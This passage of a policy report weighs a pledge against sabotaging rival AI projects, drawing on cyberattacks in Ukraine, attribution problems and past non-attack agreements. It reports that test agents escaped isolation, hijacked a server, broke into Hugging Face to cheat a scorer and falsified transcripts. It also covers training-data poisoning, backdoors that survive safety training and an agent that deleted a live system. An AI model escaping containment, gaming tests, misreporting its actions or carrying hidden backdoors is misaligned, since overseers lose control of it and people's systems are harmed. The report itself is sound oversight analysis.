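The transfer meant that one missile could no longer destroy the only copy of a ministry's records. Microsoft says this is one reason the early attacks had limited effect on government operations. In February 2025, the digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said that more than 100 registers and other systems had moved to the cloud and that a new resolution would let the data stay abroad after the war (dev.ua's *The government supported a resolution on regulating cloud services*).

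### Kyivstar

Ukraine could not move its telephone network abroad. At about 5 a.m. on December 12, 2023, hackers began destroying the internal systems of Kyivstar, the country's largest mobile operator. Some 24 million users lost service for days. Illia Vitiuk, then head of cybersecurity at Ukraine's security service, the SBU, told Reuters that the hackers had wiped "almost everything", including thousands of virtual servers and PCs (Insurance Journal, 2024). He said they had been inside the systems since at least May and had probably had full access since November.

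Some cash machines stopped working, and air-raid sirens malfunctioned in some regions. The armed forces were largely unaffected because they used other systems. A week after the attack, Kyivstar's parent company, VEON, announced that every type of service was working again (*Kyivstar restores services in all categories*, 2023). Kyivstar's chief executive declared the restoration complete a day later. VEON estimated that compensating customers would cost about $95 million in lost revenue (*Kyivstar completes preliminary assessment of the financial impact of the cyberattack*).

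Kyivstar also loses up to ten mobile sites a month to physical attacks near the front and the Russian border. Its technology chief told Mobile Europe that this damage affects only the area around each site, whereas the hack disrupted the whole country. If an AI company spread its chips over many sites but controlled them all through one set of administrator accounts, a single hack could similarly disrupt every site.

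Vitiuk did not know why the hackers had chosen that day. "Maybe some colonel wanted to become a general," he said. Russia did not launch a major missile attack while people were cut off, and by wrecking the network the hackers lost the ability to locate phones and read text messages. A state that is secretly reading a rival's AI research has a similar reason not to destroy the computers, since it would lose its access. A pledge that permits spying would preserve that reason.

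### The Justice Ministry registers

On December 19, 2024, Ukraine announced that a cyberattack had disrupted its state registers, about 60 databases that record property, companies, births, court decisions and other information. Ukraine's security service, the SBU, suspected hackers linked to Russian military intelligence and thought they had spent several months preparing, according to The Record's *Ukraine's state registers hit with one of Russia's largest cyberattacks, officials say* (2024). Property sales stopped, and officials recorded births and marriages on paper. Diia, a government app with more than 21 million users, suspended dozens of services.

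The government promised to restore the registers in two weeks. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's Ministry of Justice restores all key services of main state register* (2025) reports that three registers used by notaries came back on December 30 and the civil registry on January 4. The property register took until January 20, 32 days after the announcement, according to Baker McKenzie's *Ukraine* (2025).

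XakNet, a pro-Russian group, claimed to have deleted both the main databases and backup copies on servers in Poland. Ukraine's justice minister, Olha Stefanishyna, at first said that servers abroad might have been affected, but later insisted that no data had been lost, according to Ukrinform's *State registers fully restored following cyberattack, Ukrainian data remain intact*. XakNet's claim about Poland remains unverified. Still, a foreign backup is little use if the same stolen password can delete both it and the original, so an AI developer would need at least one copy of its weights that its ordinary administrators could not reach over the network.

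Some Ukrainian specialists blamed how the government had built the system. Karla Wagner, who coordinates Ukrainian hackers, argued in the Kyiv Independent's *Massive Russian hack on Ukrainian database shows cracks in digitalization drive* that officials had put services online too fast and centralized them too much. Frontier AI companies are also building fast and may make similar mistakes.

### Ukrainian attacks on Russian companies

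Ukrainians have attacked Russian networks too, but many of the reports come from the attackers. In April 2024, sources in the SBU told Ukrainian media that hackers had destroyed the data center of OwenCloud, a Russian cloud provider whose customers, they said, included arms makers and energy companies. The extent of the damage is unverified. An attack in January 2025 is better documented. A group called the Ukrainian Cyber Alliance said it had wiped the systems of Nodex, an internet provider in St. Petersburg. Nodex acknowledged that an attack had destroyed its network, which it said it was restoring from backups.

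In July 2025, the airline Aeroflot canceled dozens of flights, and Russian prosecutors confirmed that hackers were the cause. A pro-Ukrainian group and a Belarusian one claimed to have destroyed about 7,000 of Aeroflot's servers, but the airline was flying a nearly normal schedule within two days. Either the groups exaggerated or Aeroflot could operate without most of those servers for a while.

Other claims have weaker support. The Kyiv Independent reports, without separate confirmation, that former SBU cybersecurity officer Mykyta Knysh helped organize a hack that stopped digital voting on Russia's government services portal. In January 2025, hackers of unknown affiliation said they had breached the Russian property registry, which denied it (The Record's *Ukraine restores state registers after suspected Russian cyberattack*). Days later, an attack shut down Slovakia's land registry. A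 Slovak minister said there were "strong indications" that it came from Ukraine, but it was unclear who was responsible.

### Cutting the power

An attacker can also disable a data center through the power grid. In December 2015, a Russian hacking group known as Sandworm caused a blackout that affected more than 230,000 Ukrainians, but engineers restored power within hours by operating switches manually. Sandworm attacked the grid again in 2016. In spring 2024, Ukraine thwarted an attack on its energy and water systems (RIA's *Ukraine war*, a report by Estonia's cybersecurity authority).

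In late December 2025, hackers attacked two heat and power plants in Poland, along with systems for managing electricity. The security company ESET found new data-wiping malware and attributed the attack to Sandworm, according to ThaiCERT's *Sandworm Hackers Target Polish Power Plants Using DynoWiper Malware* (2026). Poland blamed a Russian spy agency and counted about 30 energy sites among the targets. The power stayed on, but a deputy prime minister said the country had come "very close" to outages (Euromaidan Press' *Poland traces December cyberattacks on 30 energy sites to Russian spy agency*).

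Missiles and drones have done far more lasting damage to Ukraine's electricity supply. Ukrainian officials said Russia knocked out about nine gigawatts of generating capacity in the first half of 2024. A large transformer can take a year or more to replace. A draft plan by Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation, *Концепція розвитку хмарних послуг в Україні на період 2026–2031 років* ("Concept for the development of cloud services in Ukraine for 2026–2031"), lists the chronic power shortage as a threat to digital government, alongside cyberattacks and strikes on data centers.

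A diesel generator can keep a ministry's servers running, but a frontier data center would struggle to run on diesel. Generators burn roughly a quarter of a liter per kilowatt-hour, so a one-gigawatt data center would need 250,000 liters an hour, or six million liters a day, enough to fill about 200 tanker trucks. Some developers build their own gas-fired plants and depend less on the grid, but an attacker could then target the turbines or the pipeline.

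Attacking the grid would also cut power to homes and hospitals. A state that wanted to stop one AI project without starting a war would have reason to avoid this, and the draft pledge would forbid it.

### Copying a model is easier than moving a data center

Ukraine's transfer of data to the cloud is a good precedent for saving model weights. At ten gigabits per second, sending the 10 petabytes that Amazon moved would have taken about three months, which helps explain why the company used suitcase-sized storage devices. At the same speed, a model with a trillion weights, stored in two terabytes, would take less than half an hour to send.

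Ukraine's ministries could also keep working after the move, because they needed only a modest amount of computing and European data centers had room for them. A developer that lost a gigawatt-scale training site would need hundreds of thousands of advanced chips to replace it, and nobody keeps that many idle. The developer could save its finished model by moving the weights abroad, but it still couldn't train the next one. Chinese developers would have more trouble renting replacement computing, because American companies run many of the world's largest clouds and US export rules limit what those companies may rent to them.

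Recovery is much faster when the hardware survives.

| Attack | Damage | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Viasat, 2022 | Overwritten memory in tens of thousands of modems | Network stable within days; replacement modems still going out five weeks later |
| Kyivstar, 2023 | Thousands of wiped virtual servers and PCs | 8 days |
| State registers, 2024–2025 | Disruption of about 60 databases | First registers back in 11 days, the last critical ones in 32 |
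| Amazon in the Gulf, 2026 | Burned and damaged buildings | Some sites still not restored after six months |

By this standard, hackers who wiped an AI data center's software might delay its owner by a week to a month, provided a good copy of the weights survived. That is a short delay unless the race is very close. Hackers might do more harm by corrupting the chips' built-in software. A factory reset could revive Viasat's modems, and modems are cheap to replace. But an advanced AI chip can cost tens of thousands of dollars, and technicians might have to repair a huge number of them one by one.

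These recovery times also come from a country at war, where officials and engineers treated each attack as an emergency. A private company in peacetime might take longer to realize it had been attacked.

### Harm to countries outside the war

In 2017, Sandworm released NotPetya, a program that wiped Ukrainian computers and then spread around the world by itself, causing an estimated $10–11 billion in damage. Microsoft says Russia was more careful in 2022 and confined its wipers to particular Ukrainian networks. The Viasat attack still crossed borders, because Ukrainians and Germans used the same satellite service.

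AI developers use many of the same software tools, so a saboteur who corrupted one tool to spoil a single rival's training run could harm developers everywhere, including in the saboteur's own country. A frontier model may also have customers in dozens of countries, all of whom would lose service if hackers disabled it. Those countries' governments would have reason to support a non-sabotage pledge even if they had no frontier AI project of their own.

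### Restraint between enemies

Russia and Ukraine showed little restraint towards each other's networks, but they were already fighting a full-scale war, and neither was known to have a frontier AI project that it could lose in retaliation. Their conduct is therefore weak evidence about how the United States and China would behave in peacetime.

Russia aimed missiles at a government data center in Ukraine, but it is not known to have fired any at the data centers elsewhere in Europe that took over the work. The most likely reason is that many of these are in NATO countries, and a strike on one could have started a much larger war. Hackers had less to fear, and they attacked Polish power plants. If the United States and China are guided by the same fears, they already have reason not to strike each other's data centers, and a promise not to do so would mostly confirm that restraint. Promising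 not to hack them would require much more of both countries.

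## Could a secret violation be detected and traced to a state?

A promise not to hack a rival's AI projects means little if the rival can't tell when it has been broken. The victim has to notice that something has gone wrong, establish that it was deliberate, and work out which state was responsible. How hard this is depends on the kind of sabotage.

A missile strike is obvious, and radar or wreckage will usually show where the missile came from. A covert explosion is just as easy to notice but much harder to trace. When explosions wrecked the Nord Stream gas pipelines under the Baltic Sea in September 2022, seismologists recorded them at once, and Swedish prosecutors confirmed traces of explosives within two months. But Sweden and Denmark closed their investigations in 2024 without naming a culprit. Three years after the explosions, German prosecutors were pursuing individual Ukrainian suspects,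 while Kyiv denied any role. An attack may also have no state behind it. According to the American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026), protesters and anti-AI groups have used homemade explosives against generators and other outdoor equipment at US data centers.

A hacker who causes an outage attracts attention, but a careful intruder can stay hidden for months, as the Volt Typhoon hackers did for ten months inside a small electricity and water utility in Massachusetts. Once investigators find malicious software, they can usually rule out an accident. To name a state, they compare the software, the servers and the attackers' working hours with those in earlier cases. These clues can all mislead, because hackers copy each other's tools and work through computers in other countries. Western governments took eleven weeks to publicly blame Russia for the Viasat attack, even though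 it coincided with Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

An employee with a valid password could sabotage a data center without breaking in. The company may know whose account deleted a file, but an honest mistake can look the same as sabotage. Even proof that the employee did it on purpose wouldn't implicate a state, since the motive may have been a grudge. Investigators would need bank records, messages or a confession to show that a foreign agency had paid or blackmailed the employee. The American Security Project notes that no federal rule requires background checks for people with access to AI data centers. Owners also rarely report physical intrusions, because no law requires it.

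Corrupted data and hardware are the hardest sabotage to notice because the training run continues, and the model turns out worse than expected or misbehaves only in rare circumstances. If engineers find a bad chip, it may just have a manufacturing fault. Tracing the sabotage to a state is also hard, because many people will have handled the chip and anyone can post poisoned text anonymously.

### Failures that happen anyway

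Ordinary faults often interrupt large training runs. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reported 466 interruptions during 54 days of training, 419 of them unplanned, or about one every three hours. Meta attributed about 78 percent of the unplanned interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Software handled nearly all the interruptions, and only three required significant work by engineers. A saboteur who caused one extra crash a day would have raised the daily average of unplanned interruptions from about eight to about nine.

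Newer figures are similar. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes a job on about 32,000 chips that was interrupted 2.3 times a day for every 1,000 servers. At the usual eight chips per server, that is about nine interruptions a day. The rate per chip was roughly 40 percent lower than Llama 3's, but the job used twice as many chips.

Silent data corruption is harder to notice than a crash because a chip produces wrong results without any error message. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites Meta's finding that it caused six of the Llama 3 interruptions, and Google's estimate that it happened every week or two during training of the Gemini models. On the 32,000-chip job, numerical errors and silent corruption caused 37 interruptions. Engineers traced them all to seven servers, but finding a cause took from several hours to several days.

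*The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites figures published by ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. Over three months on 9,600 chips, the company's monitoring software detected 38,236 failures with a clear error signal and 5,948 without one. It found the latter by watching for sudden jumps in the loss or in the slopes used to update the weights, so it caught them only after they had begun to affect training.

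Engineers can look for such faults by repeating part of a training run on different chips. If they make training deterministic, so that the same data in the same order always gives the same result, the rerun should produce identical weights. A mismatch means that one set of chips made errors, but it doesn't show whether those chips were defective or someone had tampered with them. Heavy training can bring out defects that factory tests missed. A rerun also won't expose poisoned text, because the model would learn from it both times.

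### Poisoned text and hidden behavior

Poisoned training text is easier to plant than to find. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. Nearly the same number worked on a small model and on one about 20 times as large, although the larger one had trained on far more text. A developer who checked random samples of its training data would therefore be very unlikely to find the poison. The researchers tested only a simple fault, in models much smaller than frontier ones, and more useful sabotage might take more documents.

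Later training may not remove the fault. In an experiment published in 2024, Anthropic researchers trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. The behavior survived standard safety training. Training a model specifically against the bad behavior sometimes taught it to hide that behavior better.

Investigators do better if they can examine a model's weights and training data. In 2025 Anthropic gave four teams a model with a secret objective. The three teams with that access discovered the objective, but the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not. All four knew there was something to find, but a developer would not know that. A foreign inspector who could only question a finished model would be in the fourth team's position.

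### How much a warning sign proves

Suppose someone sabotages 1 percent of training runs. A particular warning sign, such as an unexplained drop in test scores, appears in 80 percent of sabotaged runs and 10 percent of healthy ones. If a run shows the sign, the probability of sabotage is

(0.01 × 0.8) ÷ (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.1) = 0.008 ÷ 0.107 ≈ 7.5%

Out of 1,000 runs, 8 sabotaged runs and 99 healthy ones would show the sign. A government that retaliated each time it saw the sign would be wrong more than nine times out of ten.

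A second sign of the same quality would raise the probability to 39 percent, and a third to 84 percent. These figures assume that the signs are independent, but one faulty batch of chips could produce all three. A sign that appeared in only 0.1 percent of healthy runs would be better evidence, raising the probability to 89 percent by itself. Malicious software on a server might be that rare in healthy runs, but disappointing results are far too common.

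The chance a government assigns to sabotage also depends on how common it thought sabotage was beforehand. A government that thought its rival sabotaged 10 percent of runs would put the chance of sabotage at 47 percent after seeing the original sign. The same broken chip therefore looks more like an attack during a crisis, when suspicion is already higher. If both governments believed in a non-sabotage pledge, they would start from a lower estimate and have fewer false alarms, but a state that cheated would also escape suspicion more easily.

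Investigators cannot identify the culprit from any of these figures. If they are 84 percent sure that the run was sabotaged, and 70 percent sure that China was responsible if it was, they should be only 59 percent sure that China sabotaged it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 an intruder broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had run the attack from beginning to end. The company had logged more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions, brought in outside specialists and told law enforcement. The company still didn't know which AI model had powered the agents, and it named no culprit.

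The agents belonged to OpenAI, which had been testing how well its models could hack. For the test, it had switched off some safeguards and tried to isolate the agents from the internet. OpenAI later published the dates.

| July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 | Agents in the test reach the public internet |
| 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
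| 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate unusual activity on its own network |
| 20 | OpenAI links its agents to the attack and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 | OpenAI discloses its role publicly |

So OpenAI needed a week after the attack ended to learn that its own agents were responsible. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed earlier clues. On June 26, agents took control of an internal server. The next day, a monitoring tool detected agents probing the internal network, and staff let the test continue. OpenAI did not discover the server takeover until July 5, when it shut the server down. It resumed its hacking tests on July 7.

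The two companies solved the case by comparing evidence, after neither had made the connection alone. OpenAI found login credentials for Hugging Face among files its agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials after the attack, and had found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the agents' conduct for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of them impossible tasks. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could cheat.

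*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) proposes separating three questions in cases like this: whose system carried out the operation, who deployed it, and who gave the orders. Answering one does not settle the others. In the Hugging Face case, the system was OpenAI's and OpenAI had deployed it, but its staff had ordered a test and nobody had ordered an attack. A victim that traced only the system might have concluded that an American company had attacked it deliberately.

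### An escaped AI or a foreign state?

Suppose the same agents had broken into a Chinese AI developer during a crisis over Taiwan. Chinese investigators would have found thousands of skilled attacks and the name of an American company's server. The US government would have truthfully denied any involvement, but for a week it could not have explained what had happened. Two months before the Hugging Face attack, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University warned that a malfunctioning AI could look like a deliberate attack, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

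In four runs of RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, people playing senior US officials faced a massive cyberattack from an unknown source. Their preferred response depended on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI, and the three responses were incompatible. About a week later in the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. A real government might already have retaliated against China by then.

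The attacker's behavior may help show whether an attack came from a state or from an AI system outside human control. For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experts about how to detect such systems. The experts thought one of the best signs was a mismatch between ability and purpose, such as state-level skill used for a trivial goal. The attack on Hugging Face fits, since the agents broke into a major company to cheat on a test. But a state that knew about this sign could make its own attack look pointless. Bollinger and colleagues also recommend monitoring traffic to the few cloud companies that run the most capable models, but this would not reveal agents that a government ran in its own data center.

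A developer's own AI can also cause damage that resembles sabotage. Bollinger and her colleagues describe an Amazon coding agent that was supposed to fix a routine bug in December 2025 but instead deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage.

A state could exploit this confusion by attacking with AI agents and then claiming to have lost control of them. That excuse might have sounded absurd before 2026, but now there is a real example. The victim would struggle to disprove the claim because its records show only what the agents did to its systems. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) points out that such records don't reveal which account directed the agents. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that AI could make confident attribution impossible, partly by producing disinformation about who was responsible.

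It is probably possible to detect a secret violation and trace it to a state, at least when the attackers rent their AI from someone else. In 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers had used its model Claude against about 30 companies and government agencies, and it blamed a group sponsored by the Chinese state (Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says it has foiled the first-ever AI-orchestrated cyber attack*). Anthropic was well placed to investigate because the hackers had used its own product. A state that ran its own model would avoid this kind of exposure.

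The draft pledge covers only intentional acts, so an attack by an AI system that had genuinely escaped would not violate it. To discourage false claims of escape, the pledge could require a state to stop any attack by an AI system running on its territory, hand over the relevant records and pay for the damage, whether or not anyone had intended the attack. A state that faked an escape would then have to produce convincing records of one.

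### Hotlines, records and investigators

Once OpenAI had a lead, the two companies connected their cases in less than a day. Governments could do the same over a hotline, and Xiao has called for such a channel. A denial would prove little, because a guilty state would also deny it, and a state whose AI had escaped might not know the truth. The hotline would be more useful if the accused state had to answer with evidence, such as the records of a server the victim had identified. The two sides could begin by exchanging digital fingerprints, short codes calculated from suspicious files or stolen credentials. They would learn of any match without handing over the files themselves.

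This works only if the attacker can't alter the records. A common protection gives each log entry a code that depends on the entry before it, so anyone who changes an old entry has to change every later code too. The owner keeps a copy on a separate machine to expose such changes. But a secure log also preserves entries that were false when they were recorded. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated, though only on a small scale, by making it appear that they had run a different command. The monitoring software therefore has to run where the agents, or a dishonest administrator, can't reach it.

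Both governments would also need to agree in advance on which records to keep, how to copy them and how much evidence justifies an accusation. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports reciprocal exchanges on incident reporting, but she says China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks defined by the United States alone. The choice of software for analyzing the records could also cause disputes. When Hugging Face tried to analyze its attacker's log with commercial AI models, the models' safety filters blocked the requests because the log contained real attack code. The company turned to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that it could run on its own computers, and finished in hours what it said would usually take days. Investigators in either country might hesitate to rely on the other country's model in a case against that country.

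An outside investigator could help with disputes of this kind. METR had urged AI companies to log serious incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate or review the worst of them, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR's own investigation shows how much such work depends on its terms. Its three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, accepted no fee and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. But OpenAI decided what they could investigate, excluding its own handling of the incident, and could remove non-public information from their report. The researchers left much of the analysis to AI agents because there was so much material, and they described the agents as often unreliable. They also admitted that, while editing, they had considered whether their conduct might discourage other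 companies from inviting investigators.

One reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong wanted investigators to have the access and independence of the US agency that examines plane crashes. Governments would need investigators with similar powers, and would need to agree on the terms before any suspicious failure, because a state under suspicion would try to narrow them. A joint American and Chinese team would have some credibility in both capitals but might never agree. Experts from a third country could break the deadlock, but most people who understand frontier training work for the companies involved.

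### What proof would reveal

The best evidence of who ordered an attack often comes from spying, and publishing it may show the accused state how the spies got in. In December 2014 the FBI blamed North Korea for hacking Sony Pictures but withheld much of its evidence to protect its sources, and some security experts were unconvinced. The New York Times reported a month later that American intelligence had been inside North Korean networks since 2010, and that this access had helped persuade President Obama that North Korea was responsible.

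An AI developer has a similar problem, because proving that someone corrupted a training run might require showing outsiders its code, its data and what a healthy run looks like. OpenAI was cautious even with invited American researchers. To protect its intellectual property, it removed some figures and part of one agent's name from their report, and it allowed them only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. It would presumably be far more reluctant to show such material to Chinese experts. If the project was secret, complaining about sabotage would reveal that it existed. The accused state could hardly prove its innocence without opening its intelligence agencies' files.

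Neutral inspectors could examine the evidence in private and publish only their conclusion, if both governments trusted them. Or the victim could confront its rival privately, revealing just enough to show that it knew who was responsible. That might deter a second attack, but other countries would not hear of the first, so the violator's reputation would not suffer.

A victim can protect itself without proving anything. It can replace suspect chips, restore an older copy of the weights and change its passwords. These steps take time and money, but they make sense even if the chance of sabotage is well below half, and most of them would also help if the cause was an accident.

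## How have earlier promises not to attack fared?

Rival states have sometimes promised not to attack each other's most sensitive facilities. India and Pakistan have kept one such promise for more than three decades, although neither can inspect the other's sites.

### Nuclear sites in India and Pakistan

After Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in 1981, Pakistan received intelligence reports that India might attack its uranium enrichment plants. Mehmood (2024), in *Assessing the Efficacy of the India-Pakistan Agreement on Prohibition of Attack*, describes a 1983 meeting in Vienna at which Pakistan's chief nuclear scientist warned his Indian counterpart that Pakistan would retaliate against nuclear facilities in Mumbai. In December 1985 the two countries' leaders promised at a joint press conference not to attack each other's nuclear sites. Their diplomats took three years to turn this promise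 into a written agreement.

The *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement* (Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 1988) is very short. It requires each country to refrain from "any action aimed at causing the destruction of, or damage to" the other's nuclear installations, and not to encourage anyone else to attack them. These installations include reactors, enrichment plants and stores of radioactive material. Every January 1, each government sends the other the latitude and longitude of its sites.

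The lists are deliberately vague. The 1999 lists, the only ones available to the public, give coordinates only to the minute. Mehmood estimates that a site could be anywhere within a circle three to six kilometers in radius. The agreement also has no inspectors and no body to settle disputes. Pakistan had wanted a clause on regular contacts, but India feared that this would lead to inspections, and Pakistan gave way.

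Mehmood argues that a country may leave secret sites off its list. This is a generous reading, because the text refers to each party's installations and makes no exceptions. But neither government has publicly accused the other of sending an incomplete list, perhaps because both benefit from the ambiguity.

India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025. They still exchanged lists of their nuclear installations on January 1, 2026, for the 35th year in a row, according to Indian Defense News' *India, Pakistan Exchange List of Nuclear Installations* (2026). The exchanges had also continued through the Kargil war of 1999 and several later crises. Stanley Center's *Through the Sands of Time* (2024) calls their agreement not to attack these sites the only one the two countries have "unfailingly implemented".

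A later disclosure complicates this record. Rumors spread during the 2025 fighting that India had hit Kirana Hills, an area associated with Pakistan's nuclear program, but an Indian air marshal denied them. In August 2026 General Anil Chauhan, who had recently retired as head of India's armed forces, said that an Indian weapon had probably hit the hills by accident. The weapon was a loitering munition, a drone that circles in search of a target and then dives into it, and it had been looking for radars about 10 kilometers away. Asianet Newsable's *Loitering munition must have hit Pak's Kirana Hills* quotes him as saying that such a weapon flies for about two hours and, if it finds no target, "comes down and hits somewhere".

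If Chauhan is right, India did not break the agreement, which forbids only actions "aimed at" damage. But a retired major general, Dhruv Katoch, accepted that India had not intended to hit the hills yet said that the weapon had struck "very, very accurately", according to Prokerala's *Experts react to ex-CDS Chauhan's remarks on Kirana Hills incident* (2026). In 2025 the IAEA ruled out a radiation leak, but The Tribune's *Former CDS's Kirana Hills remarks raise questions on India's Operation Sindoor* points out that this did not establish whether a weapon had landed in the hills. The two countries have no agreed account of what happened and no joint body that could produce one. The January 2026 exchange came before Chauhan's admission, so it shows only that the agreement survived the war and the rumors.

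It is hard to tell how much the agreement has contributed. India and Pakistan had not bombed each other's nuclear sites before 1988 either, and both can now retaliate with nuclear weapons. According to Mehmood, the nuclear policy analyst Toby Dalton considers the agreement largely symbolic because deterrence is what really prevents attacks. Mehmood replies that the agreement let both countries relax the air defenses around their nuclear sites, though he infers this and does not document it. The agreement did not end suspicion. In May 1998, hours before its first nuclear tests, Pakistan warned India against attacking its nuclear sites. India cited the agreement in response, so the agreement at least gave it a ready way to offer reassurance.

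The United States and China could copy the yearly lists, which would reduce arguments about which data centers the pledge protects. Blurred coordinates would work less well, because a circle six kilometers in radius covers 113 square kilometers, and in northern Virginia that could include dozens of data centers with no part in frontier AI. The agreement does not mention hacking, and Mehmood recommends a separate ban on disruptive cyberattacks against nuclear sites.

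Extending such a promise to new targets can be harder than making it. India proposed in 1994 and 1998 that its agreement with Pakistan also protect cities and economic centers. Pakistan refused because it relies on the threat to such targets to offset India's stronger conventional forces. A state that sees hacking as its best answer to a stronger rival might likewise promise not to launch missiles at data centers but refuse to give up hacking them.

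### Verification satellites

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missiles and missile defenses. They had no inspectors, so each side used spy satellites and other intelligence equipment to check on the other. Neither government discussed its satellites in public, and the agreements called this equipment "national technical means of verification". The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites* describes the phrase as a euphemism that both sides found acceptable.

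Article XII of the 1972 *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (University of Minnesota Human Rights Library) forbade each side to interfere with the other's verification equipment or deliberately hide weapons from it. Article XIII set up a joint commission whose tasks included discussing unintended interference. If a satellite failed, its owner could therefore raise the matter there before treating it as an attack. A hotline would let rival states do the same when an AI training run fails suspiciously.

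Neither superpower is known to have destroyed one of the other's satellites, but the promise did not stop them from building weapons that could. The Soviet Union paused its anti-satellite tests after 1971 and resumed them in 1976, although another article in The Space Review describes the testing as continuing despite the agreement. The tests used the Soviet Union's own satellites as targets, so they improved its ability to attack American ones without breaking the promise. A pledge not to sabotage AI projects would leave the same gap if states could keep developing tools to attack them.

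Milder interference was harder to judge. In 1984 the Heritage Foundation's *Violating SALT* cited reports that the Soviet Union was jamming American satellites during Soviet missile tests. The foundation was arguing for an American anti-satellite weapon, so it had a reason to believe them. In 1991 the Los Angeles Times' *Despite Thaw, U.S. Continues 'Hosing' of Soviet Satellites* reported that the United States was bouncing lasers off Soviet spy satellites from Hawaii. Critics thought the aim was to blind the satellites temporarily, but officials said the United States was only measuring their distance to gather intelligence. A hacker caught inside a data center could similarly claim to be only gathering intelligence.

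The promise also depended on treaties about other things. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, on six months' notice. Later treaties repeated the promise, most recently New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons and expired on February 5, 2026. CFR's *Nukes Without Limits* warns that if an early-warning satellite goes blind now, analysts may suspect that a nuclear attack has begun. A non-sabotage pledge that was part of a larger AI treaty could end with that treaty, even if both sides still wanted the pledge.

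A more basic difference is that each superpower benefited from its rival's satellites, because a rival that could not see whether an attack was coming might panic. A state gets no such benefit from its rival's AI training runs. The precedent therefore applies better to the equipment for monitoring a pledge than to the AI projects themselves. States might agree quite readily not to tamper with each other's hotlines, security logs or surveillance satellites.

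### Commercial hacking

In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets by hacking to give its companies a competitive advantage. They did not promise to stop ordinary spying. They set up a hotline and regular talks between senior officials on cybercrime, but no inspections. Evidence about whether the governments kept the promise came mostly from security companies that investigated break-ins for their customers.

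In June 2016 FireEye, an American security company, reported that successful intrusions by hackers based in China had dropped sharply, but the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise. The United States had charged five Chinese military officers with commercial hacking in May 2014, and it threatened sanctions shortly before the 2015 summit. Xi was also reorganizing the armed forces and cracking down on corruption, which may have stopped officers from hacking for private profit. Another possible explanation is that China moved the work to more skilled hackers, whose intrusions security companies noticed less often.

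These explanations are compatible, and nobody can say how much of the fall each explains. The promise may mostly have confirmed a change China was already making, though a public commitment would still have made that change more awkward to reverse.

The restraint was never complete and did not last. CrowdStrike, another security company, reported that hackers it linked to China had tried to break into American technology and drug companies from the day after the announcement. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said that China had gone well beyond the bounds of the agreement, but that attacks had fallen dramatically after it. The next month the United States charged two Chinese men with a long campaign of theft on behalf of China's Ministry of State Security. China denied the accusations. By then the two countries were in a trade war, so China had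 less to gain from pleasing the United States.

The 2015 promise is the closest of these precedents to a ban on secretly hacking AI projects, and the least reassuring. A fall in detected sabotage could mean that a rival had stopped or that it had become better at hiding. Another weakness was that a breach of the 2015 promise depended on who would use the stolen secrets. A victim could prove that hackers had copied its designs and still be unable to show that the designs were meant for a company rather than an army. A non-sabotage pledge could avoid that problem by forbidding deliberate damage whatever its purpose.

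### Anti-satellite tests

The United States made a much narrower promise on April 18, 2022, when Vice President Kamala Harris announced that it would not conduct destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles. Five months earlier, Russia had blown up one of its own satellites, creating more than 1,500 pieces of trackable debris. The United States asked for nothing in return, so it could act at once.

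Canada, New Zealand, Japan, Germany, Britain and others soon followed, and 37 countries had made the promise by late 2023. In December 2022, 155 countries voted for a UN General Assembly resolution calling for the same restraint, but Russia and China voted against it and India abstained. Those three are the only countries besides the United States that have destroyed satellites in missile tests, so none of the countries that followed the United States had ever conducted the kind of test they gave up.

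No country was known to have carried out such a test in the first three years after the announcement. That is a good sign but weak evidence that the pledge had an effect, because destructive tests were already rare and their debris endangers the tester's own satellites.

Cheating would be easy to detect, since radar can track the fragments of a destroyed satellite. The pledge is clear because it is narrow. The United States may still own anti-satellite missiles, use them in war, or jam and hack satellites. A promise not to launch missiles at a rival's data centers would be similarly clear, and a government could make it alone. It might win support from many countries without frontier AI projects but not from the one rival that mattered.

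### Rules that did not stop strikes on nuclear sites

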